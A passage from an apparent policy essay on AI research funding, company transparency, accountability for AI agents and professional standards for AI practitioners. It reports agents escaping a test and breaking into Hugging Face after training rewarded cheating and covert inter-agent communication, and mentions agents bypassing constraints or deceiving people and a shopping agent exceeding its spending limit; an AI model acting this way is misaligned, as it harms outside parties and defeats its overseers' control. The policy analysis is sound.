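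Conitzer and Russell ask whether partnerships with industry could solve the shortage of computing power or would create "too large a conflict of interest". The conflict can matter even if the company never threatens anyone. For example, if a laboratory's three doctoral students all depend on one company's credits, a professor who finds a serious flaw in the company's model may soften the wording without being asked, because publishing the finding might put the next award at risk. Vague terms make this worse, because researchers who don't know when their access will end have more reason to keep the company happy.

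A fixed term of access, a written right to publish and a ban on ending access because of unwelcome results would all help protect researchers' independence. A public body could also collect computing credits from several companies and decide who gets them, so that researchers owe nothing to a particular donor. But a company that disliked the results could still give less the following year, so only public money removes the dependence on companies entirely.

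Public funding can also influence what researchers study. Allen and Taufer observe that when promotion depends on grants, faculty may reasonably study "what is fundable rather than what they consider most important". A government that wants to promote its AI industry may be reluctant to fund research that embarrasses it.

### Security and rivalry

Wider access can be dangerous. A researcher who studies how to make coding assistants insert malicious code also develops a way to do it. Testing whether a model can explain how to make a toxin may require a version without its usual safeguards. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the company can't revoke their access by closing an account.

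If each person with a copy of a model's weights had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leaking them, through carelessness or theft, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 0.5% with 50 such people and about 36% with 4,500. One response is to let many researchers ask the model questions but only a few inspect its weights, preferably on the company's own secure machines. Most researchers could then run the invoice test or something like it, but the company would still control the more revealing tests, which brings back the problem of independence.

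Companies can also use security as an excuse to deny researchers access to their models. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company refused a request because the researcher's university has weak security or because the results might be embarrassing. If the company had to give its reasons to an independent reviewer, the researcher could at least appeal.

Rossi warns in the introduction to the 2025 report that rivalry among companies and countries may affect access to research results and infrastructure, and she calls for international cooperation. Governments usually buy computing power for their own researchers, but nearly half of the respondents to AAAI's survey were from outside North America. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds tools for African languages through open collaboration. A US programme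 does little for a researcher in Nairobi who wants to test whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili, but a company could quickly give that researcher access to its model.

### Are researchers asking for money for themselves?

These calls for support are at least partly self-interested, since most signatories of the 2023 letter and most respondents to the 2025 survey came from academia. The letter's wording strengthens this objection, because the signatories asked companies to help "university-based AI researchers" and left out charities, journalists and government testers, who could also check a safety claim.

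A request for funding or access can be justified even if it benefits the people making it. That depends on whether important tests go undone for lack of money or access, just as the case for more hospital beds depends on whether patients are waiting, even though doctors also benefit from them. The survey respondents' complaint about a lack of resources for AI ethics research is weak evidence, because people in almost any field would say the same.

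The Computing Community Consortium replies that academic and industrial research are complementary. It says companies tend to work on products and gradual improvements, while academics explore ideas over five to ten years without having to make a profit. It adds that universities train most of the people companies hire. The argument about training is stronger because companies cannot easily replace that work. The argument about long-term research applies to AI research in general, so it doesn't show that the extra money would go to safety rather than, for example, to improving image generators.

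Funders could separate the public interest from self-interest by tying part of the money to independent tests and letting universities, charities and public laboratories compete for it. It would be hard to accuse academics who supported this arrangement of looking after only their own departments.

### The National AI Research Resource

The main American attempt to provide shared computing is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress asked for a plan in 2020, and in January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The proposal predated the presidents' letter by three months. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched a much smaller pilot in January 2024.

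The first 35 projects, which received computing time that May, included work on AI safety and deepfake detection, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). By September 2026 the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). Many of the projects apply AI to problems such as identifying crop pests or planning cancer treatment, and don't test AI companies' safety claims.

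The pilot combines public money with company contributions. GovExec (2026) reports that its partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. On 1 September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, and train users.

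GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the $35 million award covers operations, management and coordination, but not direct research or the purchase of infrastructure. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate $100 million NSF programme for an initial ten regional hubs. If the hubs share the money equally, each will get $10 million.

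It is fairer to compare a company's training costs with the budget of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which pays for shared computing, networks and software in many sciences. NSF (2026) reports that the office spent $249 million on about 380 awards in fiscal year 2025, not counting one very large computing facility.

- Gemini Ultra needed almost $200 million of computing in 2023.
- The office's whole annual budget would therefore have paid for about one and a quarter such models.
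- If the cost of a leading model has doubled every year since, a 2026 model needs about $1.6 billion of computing.
- The same budget would pay for less than a sixth of it.

The yearly doubling is an assumption. The computation used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, according to Allen and Taufer, but each computation has also become cheaper. Even at half the assumed cost, the office could not pay for one model in a year if it cancelled everything else.

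Governments can spend such sums. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of the most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, at $600 million each. But $249 million would pay for more than 12,000 agent tests at $20,000 each. A government can therefore fund a great deal of independent scrutiny without building a rival to Gemini, provided companies give testers access to their models.

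Shared computing may also fail to reach the researchers who most need it. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the computing time. Some concentration is natural because those universities do much of the research. Small colleges may also lack staff who know how to apply, and the new centre's training and support could help with that.

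### Science budgets since 2025

While NSF was making NAIRR permanent, the White House was trying to cut NSF's budget by more than half. The figures in the table come mainly from ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| NSF budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2026, White House request | $3.9 billion |
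| 2026, enacted by Congress | $8.75 billion |
| 2027, White House request | About $4.0 billion |
| 2027, House committee bill | $7 billion |
| 2027, research coalition's request | At least $9.9 billion |

O'Toole reports in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut* that the committee approved the bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28. The largest funding request came from the Coalition for National Science Funding, an alliance of more than 140 professional organisations, scientific societies, universities and others. Granted AI reports that the White House's 2027 request would cut the budget for basic AI research by 32%.

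The computing societies have lobbied repeatedly for research funding. In December 2024 AAAI, ACM, IEEE-USA, the Computing Research Association (CCC's parent body) and two other organisations asked Congress to fund the research agencies fully, according to the association's *Six Leading Computing Organizations Call on Congress*. In February 2025 the association's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing* criticised the dismissal of a tenth of NSF's staff as "pennywise and pound foolish". ACM and the association signed another joint statement that March, but AAAI is not among the six signatories listed in Hazenbush's *Leading Computing Organizations Urge Congress to Protect U.S. Research Investments*. In January 2026 AAAI joined six other organisations in thanking Congress for protecting research funding.

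Congress rejected most of the cut for 2026, but universities and many other scientific bodies were also lobbying, so it's hard to say how much the computing societies contributed. Unlike the presidents' letter, the societies appealed mainly to national security, economic growth and American leadership in technology. Those reasons may well persuade more legislators, but they give them no particular reason to fund tests of American companies' models.

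Researchers can also lose funding when the total is stable. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but Allen and Taufer report that it made about 20% fewer new grants and that the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Free computing time is of limited use to professors who have lost the grants that paid their students. Some new funding also favours teams that are already well organised. When the Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026, applicants had about six weeks to meet the first deadline.

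### A shared European laboratory

In 2018 the founders of CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, proposed a central facility inspired by CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence, which brings together national AI societies, backed the initiative. Holger Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, later co-chaired AAAI's chapter on reasoning.

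A central laboratory would concentrate enough computing power to train a large model, which NAIRR mostly does not do. If a government divides 9,000 GPUs equally among 900 teams, each team gets ten, which is enough for many useful experiments but not for training a large model. One big team with all the chips could train such a model and let everyone inspect its weights, data and earlier versions. Researchers could then study questions they can't study through a company account, such as when in training a model first learns to deceive its testers.

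The drawback is that somebody would have to choose the model, and hundreds of smaller projects would have to wait. The public model would also probably be weaker than the best company models, so researchers would still need access to those to check the companies' claims. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for companies as well as scientists. How much these centres help with independent testing will depend on how much computing time is reserved for people with no commercial interest.

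## What companies are asked to disclose and answer for

An outside tester who finds a fault in a company's AI system may have no power to make the company fix it or pay for the damage. Professional bodies have therefore asked companies for transparency and accountability. Transparency means disclosing how a company built, tested and used an AI system. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for what the system does.

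A company can disclose its system's faults without answering for the harm they cause, or do the reverse. Suppose a firm publishes 200 pages about its medical chatbot, including a test in which it gave dangerous advice in 3 of 100 conversations, but its terms of use put all the risk on the customer. Someone who follows bad advice may still be unable to claim compensation from anyone. A bank could instead keep its lending software secret but compensate every customer it wrongly refuses. Nobody outside the bank would then know whether later applicants faced the same fault.

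### ACM's principles from 2017 to 2022

ACM's policy committees have addressed this subject several times, first in the ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The council, a forerunner of the US Technology Policy Committee, was mainly worried about bias. ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) includes the example of a job site that sends more listings for well-paid work to men than to women.

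The council set out seven principles: awareness of possible bias, ways to question a decision and get redress, accountability, explanation, a record of where training data came from, auditability, and testing. The accountability principle is the strongest. The council wanted institutions to answer for their algorithms' decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms reached them. This would prevent a bank, for example, from avoiding responsibility by buying software that nobody understood.

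The seven principles are about procedure. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who worked on ACM's later statements, described them in *AI Magazine* as a way to increase human oversight of systems rather than a specific ethics for them (*Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, 2020). A lender could follow all seven and still have a harsh lending policy, but outsiders would be able to see that it was harsh.

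ACM's European policy committee endorsed the statement, and the two committees reissued it jointly in May 2017, according to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). Neither the statement nor its successors are official ACM policy, which only ACM's Council or Executive Committee can adopt.

The US and European committees replaced the seven principles with nine in October 2022. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) added principles on legitimacy and competency, security and privacy, maintenance, and environmental impact, and rewrote most of the others.

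| Question | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the system exist at all? | Not covered | Only if it has a scientific basis and the people it affects see it as legitimate |
| Who answers for it? | The institution that uses it | The same, for the whole system and not just its parts |
| Who tests it? | The institution | Independent testers as well, where life and well-being depend on it |
| Can secrecy limit scrutiny? | Institutions can restrict data to qualified people | They still can, but not as a way to limit outside scrutiny |
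| Can people challenge a decision? | Regulators should encourage ways to do so | Regulators should encourage ways to do so |
| What follows a fault? | Not covered | A documented repair, and stated conditions for suspending the system |

The first row is the biggest addition. Under the 2017 principles, a company could sell software that infers personality from photographs of faces if it tested and documented the software well. Baeza-Yates and Matthews give this software as an example of a project that has no clear scientific basis and that nobody should deploy.

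They also gave governments a larger role. The 2017 council mostly encouraged good practice, but by 2022 the committees wanted policymakers to mandate audit trails, which are records that let someone reconstruct what a system did. They argued that companies cannot be relied on to balance risks to other people when the companies' own interests differ. It is a little odd that they still left the right to challenge a decision as something for regulators to encourage, since an audit trail is useful to an ordinary person only if they can appeal.

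Under two smaller provisions, developers should give third parties access for tests in the public interest and remove terms of service that discourage people from publishing the results. Baeza-Yates and Matthews also warn against using transparency to "transfer responsibility to other parties", as the chatbot company did with its 200 pages.

### A refused loan

The 2022 principles call for more transparency than usual in some areas, including credit. Suppose a baker asks her bank for £10,000 to buy an oven. The bank's software estimates a 12% chance that she will not repay, and the bank refuses.

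The bank earns £500 if the applicant repays and loses the full £10,000 if she doesn't, so it needs 20 good loans to make up for one bad one and breaks even when the chance of default is about 4.8%. Of every 100 applicants with her score, 12 would default, so refusing her makes business sense. But the other 88 would have repaid, so lending would be the most accurate decision. Baeza-Yates and Matthews observe that the best way to set up a system is rarely the most accurate one. Here, the bank's preferred setting puts most of the mistakes on applicants. The principles don't forbid this, but they require the bank to assess the trade-off beforehand and make sure that the people affected understand it.

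The bank's training data may have caused the problem. If loan officers used to avoid the baker's district, software trained on their decisions will learn to avoid it too. The 2022 principles therefore recommend learning from actual performance where possible (here, repayment records). These are better than past decisions, but the bank has them only for people who got loans. If it lent to just 20 people in her district, it can't know much about whether others there would repay. The software should report low confidence in its estimate, and a member of staff should then look at her application.

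Her refusal letter gives low income as the reason. To check this, the bank can run her application again with a higher income. Suppose the estimate stays at 12%, but changing her postcode lowers it to 4%, which is below the break-even point. Then the real reason was where she lives, and the letter gives what Baeza-Yates and Matthews call an after-the-fact rationalisation. Nobody can make this check unless the bank kept her data and the version of the software it used that day.

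Under the eighth principle, the bank is responsible for the whole system as it deployed it, even if it bought the software from a supplier. It should document how it will fix the fault and when it would stop using the software. Its records would also let an auditor look for other people it refused because of their postcode, most of whom probably never complained.

All of this depends on the bank cooperating or a law requiring it. Baeza-Yates and Matthews call their principles "inspirational" and leave liability to legislators, so the baker can't hold the bank to a deadline or threaten it with a penalty.

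### From chatbots to agents

The 2017 and 2022 principles work best when an institution has made a decision that someone can appeal. Generative AI can do harm without such a decision. If a chatbot wrongly tells the baker's flour supplier that the baker is bankrupt, the supplier may stop giving her credit, and she may never learn why.

ACM's two committees published a third set of principles, for generative AI, in June 2023. It kept several earlier principles, such as transparency and auditability, and added four: limits on deployment and use, ownership, people's control over their personal data, and correctability. Correctability would help the baker most, since it concerns ways to record and correct a system's errors. BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023) reports that the people who wrote the principles also wanted the United States to regulate certain high-risk uses.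 One of them, Matthews, contrasted such uses with writing a poem, or with drafting text on a subject that the user knows well enough to check. Unlike that user, the flour supplier has no easy way to check what the chatbot told it about the baker.

Responsibility is even harder to establish for an AI agent, because an agent acts as well as producing text. In a 2026 brief on agentic AI, ACM described gaps in the law and in technical safeguards. It proposed authentication standards to establish which agent is acting and for whom, and delegation standards to establish what the agent is allowed to do. It also proposed audit trails and disclosures to consumers.

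Suppose a father tells a shopping agent to spend up to £150 on a child seat that fits his car. The agent buys a £290 seat that doesn't fit, from a shop that accepts no returns and pays the agent's maker a commission. The shop says it received a valid order. The card company says there was no theft because he gave the agent his card details. The agent's maker points to the warning about mistakes in its terms of use and blames the language model it licensed from another company. The model's developer says it had no control over the shopping tools. All of these replies may be true, but the father still has no refund.

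| Where responsibility gets lost | Remedy | What the remedy would restore |
|---|---|---|
| The shop can't tell that an agent is buying, or for whom | Authentication standard | A named agent with a named maker |
| Neither the shop nor the card company can see the £150 limit | Delegation standard | A reason to reject the order |
| Nobody can show whether the model, the tools or the instruction was at fault | Audit trail | Evidence for a claim |
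| The father doesn't know about the commission | Consumer disclosure | The chance to choose another agent |

The delegation standard would probably have prevented this purchase, because a computer can easily compare £290 with £150. It would do less to prevent the purchase of a seat that doesn't fit. If this seat had cost £140, the order would have passed the check.

An audit trail is of little use to the father if the agent's maker holds the only copy and has a reason to withhold it. Baeza-Yates and Matthews had already asked for public policies on where audit trails are recorded and who has access to them. Giving a copy to an independent organisation would solve this problem, but that organisation would then also learn what car he drives and how old his child is.

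Disclosure is the weakest of the four remedies, because the maker could mention its commissions on page 30 of its terms and then tell the father he had agreed to them. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers and deployers may steer agents toward their own interests, and that no existing requirement makes them disclose these conflicts. It proposes a stronger rule, a duty of loyalty for companies whose agents serve consumers, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare. If that duty covered shopping, the maker could not favour the shop to earn a commission, even if it had told the father about it. An investigator could test for disloyalty as the bank tested the baker's postcode, by repeating the request without the commission and seeing whether the agent chose a different seat. This test again requires good records.

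The father could also insist on approving every purchase. He would see the price and say no. But if his agent asks for approval forty times a day, he will soon stop reading. Larry Medsker makes a similar point in GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a brief from a research centre at George Mason University. Medsker describes three gaps that recur when agents fail:

- Nothing in the system can block an action before the agent takes it.
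- Nobody has decided in advance what should trigger human review, or what authority the reviewer has.
- The maker advertises more autonomy than the system has, and hides the human work that keeps it going.

Medsker illustrates the second gap with a case that predates today's agents. In 2018, an Uber test car killed someone in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was present and was supposed to intervene, but in practice could not.

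Some of the brief's other evidence is weaker. Medsker attributes the exposure of 483,126 patients' records to an agent that moved data without human approval, but an endnote gives the root cause as a misconfigured database at a company that supplies AI agents. This matters for accountability because requiring human approval for agents' actions would not have fixed the database. The brief also reports that 82% of US companies using agents had seen them act unexpectedly, though Medsker acknowledges that the figure comes from a survey by a company that sells products for managing agents.

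None of ACM's remedies determines who should pay for the car seat. According to D'Souza, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compares three legal approaches. Under ordinary tort law, the father would have to show that someone was at fault, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than £290. A second approach gives companies immunity in return for good governance, which could make agents safer overall but leave him with nothing. A no-fault scheme would pay him quickly without deciding who was to blame, but a careless maker might pay no more into it than a careful one unless contributions rose with the number of claims. With that adjustment, a no-fault scheme looks the most practical for small losses, though it would be a poor substitute for a court if an agent's mistake had injured the child.

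### European law and systems that keep changing

ACM's European committee had made a broader complaint in October 2025, arguing in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* that the EU's AI Act only partially addresses the risks from agents (Bellogín, Giudici et al., 2025). It was concerned that agents with badly specified objectives might take dangerous shortcuts, bypass constraints or deceive people. It also listed emotional dependence on artificial companions, job losses, market concentration, cyberattacks, impersonation, and feedback loops in which AI-generated content amplifies bias. It described all of these risks, including the malicious uses, as "systemic".

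Their central criticism is that the law treats AI as a finished product. Jun Pang, who co-wrote the brief, says in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026) that current rules assume people can understand and manage a system's behaviour once it is approved, but an agent may change afterwards or interact with other agents in ways nobody anticipated. For example, a company might have its agent assessed in January, replace the underlying model in March and connect the agent to customers' bank accounts in June, after which the January assessment would no longer describe it accurately.

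Bellogín and colleagues want governments to move from "static, product-focused regulation" to dynamic governance, in which oversight continues while a system is in use. ACM added that legislators should distinguish regulatory foresight, which concerns laws and compliance, from societal foresight, which concerns slower changes in culture and behaviour. For example, regulatory foresight covers rules about what a companion agent may say to a child, while societal foresight covers how children will learn to make friends.

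The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, so the charge that it is static goes too far. The European Commission maintains that the Act covers agents. Agents that count as high-risk systems will have to meet additional safety requirements from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type. A model's autonomy and tool use can also count towards classifying it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Developers of such models already have to manage the models' risks, including those from agentic use.

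The dates and scope of these rules are better grounds for criticism. The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the baker should eventually benefit from the stricter duties. The father probably won't, because buying a car seat is not on the list of high-risk uses. The duties on general-purpose models fall on the model's developer, which in his case was not the company that built the shopping agent or took the commission.

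Even for high-risk agents, one of the Act's safeguards may not work as intended. A person must be able to stop a high-risk system, but Tech Policy Press points out that an agent dealing with outside systems may have no safe state to return to. For example, an agent might be switching a driver to a cheaper insurer. If the driver presses stop after the agent has cancelled the old policy but before it has bought the new one, the button works but the driver is left uninsured. A better design would buy the new policy first, and automatic logs would show the driver which steps were complete.

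"Dynamic governance" could mean that companies monitor their agents continuously, or that regulators can change the rules quickly. Companies can budget for continuous monitoring, but rules that change quickly are harder to plan for and give officials a good deal of discretion. Bellogín and colleagues make a convincing case for continuous monitoring, which would have caught the changes in March and June. The case for letting regulators change the rules quickly depends on how far people trust the regulator.

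### Openness by choice or by law

The presidents of AAAI asked companies for less than either of ACM's committees did. In a 2023 letter published by AAAI, they asked technology companies to be transparent about the AI they develop and to "share information about their efforts in safety, reliability, fairness, and equity". Because the second request covers only efforts, a company could meet it by describing its safety tests without reporting the results. The presidents also asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications", but they did not ask for disclosure to be required by law.

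IASEAI went further in February 2025 and called for binding safety standards. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) describes how the association ended its first conference, at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, with a ten-point call to action that set out priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. Governments met in the same city just afterwards for the AI Action Summit. Companies that ignore a request risk only some bad publicity, whereas a government that adopted binding standards could fine them for violations.

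There is a reasonable case for leaving disclosure to companies. AI changes quickly, and a law that named a particular test could force companies to keep running it long after every model could pass it. Developers know best which results are informative. Compliance also costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs a company with a large legal department. The Center for AI Policy, which supports regulation, also reports objections that strict rules could slow innovation, harm economic growth or let rival countries take the lead. These arguments had influence at the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the pledges and the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that overregulation could "strangle" AI.

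The main argument for legal duties is that voluntary disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage. For example, two firms might each sell a similar agent to 100 customers, and both agents might have the same serious fault. If only one firm publishes the fault, 15 of its customers might move to the other, whose product is no safer. If both have to publish, customers gain nothing by moving, and both firms have a reason to fix the fault first. Baeza-Yates and Matthews rely on a version of this argument when they say that market forces are not enough. A legal duty can also make disclosures comparable, whereas each firm now chooses which tests to report.

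The Center for AI Policy goes further and concludes that voluntary commitments "have proven insufficient in the past". Its article gives no examples. An attendee wrote it after a conference whose audience, by the article's own account, was mostly committed to AI safety already. The example of the two firms does not depend on whether past commitments failed, and it applies most clearly to facts that a company would prefer to hide.

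The two approaches can therefore apply to different things. Legislators could require companies to keep audit trails, report serious incidents and let outside testers publish their findings, because these duties would still make sense if the technology changed completely. Companies and researchers could continue to choose the tests, which may need replacing every few months. The Center for AI Policy suggests dividing by risk instead, with strict requirements for high-risk uses and few for the rest. That would spare many small companies, but it would fail the father with the car seat for the same reason the AI Act does.

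### A voluntary disclosure in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI voluntarily published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released independent assessments the same day, and the security company CrowdStrike validated the findings, according to GMU CARE.

These reports contain much more than the AAAI presidents had requested. Medsker concludes that OpenAI had inadvertently rewarded its models during training for cheating and for communicating with one another, and that the failure lay in how people built and oversaw the systems. This puts the responsibility on the company, which could not plausibly blame a machine with a will of its own. Other developers can also check their own training for the same mistake.

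The technical reports came late, about five weeks after the escape, which GMU CARE dates to 21 July. For roughly the first ten days after its agents broke out, OpenAI had not connected its own models to the breach. A legal duty to report within three days would have made no difference during that time, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. It first needs to log what its agents are doing and have someone read the logs.

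The victims in this case were also outside companies, not OpenAI's customers, so consumer disclosures would not have reached them. An authentication standard would not have protected them either, because an agent that breaks in does not present credentials. Of ACM's four remedies, only the audit trail would have been much use, because it would have helped investigators trace the intrusion to its source.

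Companies are unlikely to be this open about every failure. This one had a well-known victim and worldwide publicity, so the company involved could hardly have stayed silent. Outsiders have exposed smaller failures when the evidence was public. In June 2026 the consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on agentic AI after the company GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations and found only five accurate. GPTZero could do that because anyone can look up a citation, but people outside a company cannot look up what its agents did.

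Medsker is especially concerned about the contractors that deploy agents for US defence, intelligence and civil agencies, whose accountability frameworks are "largely internal, voluntary, and untested at scale". If one of those agents makes a serious mistake on a classified project, there may be no company like Hugging Face to notice it. But unlike the baker and the father, the government, as the customer, can write audit trails, incident reports and outside inspections into its contracts, and refuse to pay a company that does not provide them.

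## Standards for the people who build AI

BCS wants work on AI to become more like medicine, where people can lose their right to practise if they do something dangerous. Contracts and laws bind companies, but an engineer inside the company may be the first person to notice a problem. If she sees that a training run is rewarding an AI agent for cheating and her manager tells her to carry on, she can obey, resign or look for someone outside who will listen. A doctor whose hospital asks for something dangerous is in a stronger position, because any doctor hired to replace her would also risk losing the right to practise.

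### What makes an occupation a profession

Professionalising an occupation usually means adding training or certification, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Quality assurance*. It can also involve codes of conduct, membership bodies, regular assessments, and titles that the law reserves for qualified people. In established professions such as medicine, practitioners must prove their competence, follow a code, and submit to oversight, and they can be disciplined or excluded.

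| Test | Doctor in the UK | Engineer who trains AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Tested competence | Medical degree, examinations and supervised training | Whatever the employer asks for |
| Code | Covers every registered doctor | Covers people who join a body such as ACM |
| Oversight | A regulator as well as the employer | Mostly the employer |
| Discipline or exclusion | Can lose the right to practise | Can lose a membership, but not the right to do the job |

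AI work comes closest to passing the test of competence, since the leading companies hire very selectively. But a company can hire people for their ability to build capable systems without asking whether they know how to check them for dangers. Training in checking AI systems is also patchy. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW, a practitioner says, "There's no university course for this."

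The clearest failure is that ACM cannot exclude anyone from the profession, so an engineer it expels can keep working. This also weakens its code of ethics, because an employer who wants her to ignore the code has more power over her than ACM does.

### The case BCS made in 2026

*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, argued for change at a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026. She compared AI with medicine, where doctors train for years and work under regulatory standards because "bad medical judgment can ruin lives". Lawyers, architects and engineers also have qualifications, codes and oversight. Logan said such structures emerge when society learns, sometimes painfully, what happens without them. She thought AI was now at a similar point, and cited the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

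The comparison works well for the size of the possible harm, but less well for how people organise the work. A doctor usually makes decisions about one patient at a time, and an investigator can often find out who made them. Hundreds of people may contribute to an AI model that millions use, and possibly no one understands all of it. Aviation is probably a closer match, because its regulators approve aircraft as well as licensing pilots and mechanics.

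Logan also presented a BCS survey of its members. AI was the biggest skills gap for 35%, and seven in ten put it in their top three. Four out of five wanted recognised ethical training or certification. These figures are good evidence of demand, but O'Sullivan does not give the number of respondents, and people who join a professional body are more likely than others to value professional standards. BCS, which offers registration, would also benefit if employers required it.

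In an earlier BCS survey, 82% of respondents thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, according to the Engineering Council's *Industry news*. But only half wanted an independent organisation, such as BCS, to uphold those standards. Many respondents apparently wanted registration but did not want an organisation like BCS to run it.

### What the assurance consortium has produced

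Logan's practical example was the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, a British group that BCS leads. Assurance means independent checking that gives other people grounds to trust a system. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed the consortium in September 2025. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists developing a voluntary code of ethics for people who do this checking as one of the consortium's first-year tasks.

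The government launched the consortium in June 2026 for an initial period of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its members include the national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should deliver in that year:

- a framework of skills and competencies;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration;
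- requirements for the information that assessors need;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

By the end of November 2026 the consortium had announced this programme but no finished code, framework or register. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. In September its *One year on* (2026) described the code and the framework as "underway" and noted that the sector still had no professional body. On 30 November Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) said only that the consortium was "driving work on the profession". This is not very surprising after five months, but the profession Logan spoke about so far exists mainly as a plan.

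The consortium is writing standards for people who check AI systems, whereas the doctors and engineers in her comparison do the work itself. Good assessors could catch a builder's mistakes, but only if the builder's employer hires them and gives them enough information. The consortium's work on access to information may therefore matter more than its code, because even a perfectly ethical assessor who sees only marketing material can't find a flaw in how a company trained its model.

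BCS recommends requiring AI practitioners to register, ideally with chartered status, its higher grade of recognition. This is stricter than the voluntary approach the government has asked for. The government also wants AI assurance to become a large industry. BCS cites a government estimate that the market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035, nearly nineteenfold, although Sue Daley of techUK spoke of sixfold growth in the same announcement. Hoping for growth on either scale gives the government some reason to keep entry easy, even if that lowers standards.

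### Three sets of rules

ACM, IEEE and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) already have rules or guidance for people who build AI.

| Instrument | What it covers | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ACM's code of ethics | Avoiding harm, honesty, privacy, competence, and thorough evaluation of systems and their risks | ACM can take action against a member |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* | Principles for designers, such as human rights, transparency and accountability | Nothing |
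| IEEE's 7000 series of standards | Design steps and measures that an organisation can adopt | The organisation cannot honestly claim to comply, and a customer may have a claim if the contract required it |
| JSAI's guidelines | Safety, control, fairness, truthful claims, and warnings about danger | No procedure for checking compliance |

ACM's booklet addresses its code of ethics to anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", which includes many people who have never joined ACM. ACM treats violations as "inconsistent with membership", so its strongest penalty is expulsion. Expulsion can hurt a professor whose reputation depends on ACM's conferences, but it means little to a developer who was never a member.

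IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 as broad guidance, and its later standards are more specific. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value and turning it into design requirements. A company building a robot for a care home might learn that residents worry about being filmed, write a requirement that the camera switches off in bathrooms, and test whether it does. IEEE 7001 defines measurable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. These standards address one of the complaints in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), that developers lacked tools for putting ethical design into practice. But adopting them is voluntary, and a company could follow every step of a process and still make a poor decision.

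JSAI's *Ethical Guidelines* (2017) have only nine articles, but some impose strong duties. Members must keep AI under control, must not make "false or unclear claims", and must warn all of society if they identify a potential danger. People who discover and report misuse should suffer no loss for it. This may not help the engineer with the cheating agent, because JSAI can't stop her employer from dismissing her.

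Matsuo (2017), who chaired JSAI's ethics committee, said there was no pressing plan to check whether papers or research projects followed the guidelines. The committee wanted to start a conversation with the public, and one panelist praised the guidelines for showing that researchers were "not mad scientists". The guidelines grew out of a scandal about sexism, but they don't mention sexism or gender, only fairness, inequality and discrimination in general.

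The ninth article requires AI itself to follow the other eight "in the same manner as the members of the JSAI" if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". Matsuo compares this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and connects it with Japanese cartoons such as *Astro Boy*, in which robots live among people. The article was meant to raise questions, including what it would mean for a machine to comply.

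The ninth article of JSAI's guidelines, which applies them to AI itself, was close to philosophy in 2017. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 would fail the second article, which forbids harming others by violating their information or property. The ninth article sets no penalty for them, and it is hard to see what one would be, since they aren't members JSAI could expel. The article is more useful as a target for developers, who could test whether an agent respects other people's property and reports dangers it finds. It would be harmful if a company used it to argue that the agent, and not the company, had broken the rules.

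### Does reading a code change decisions?

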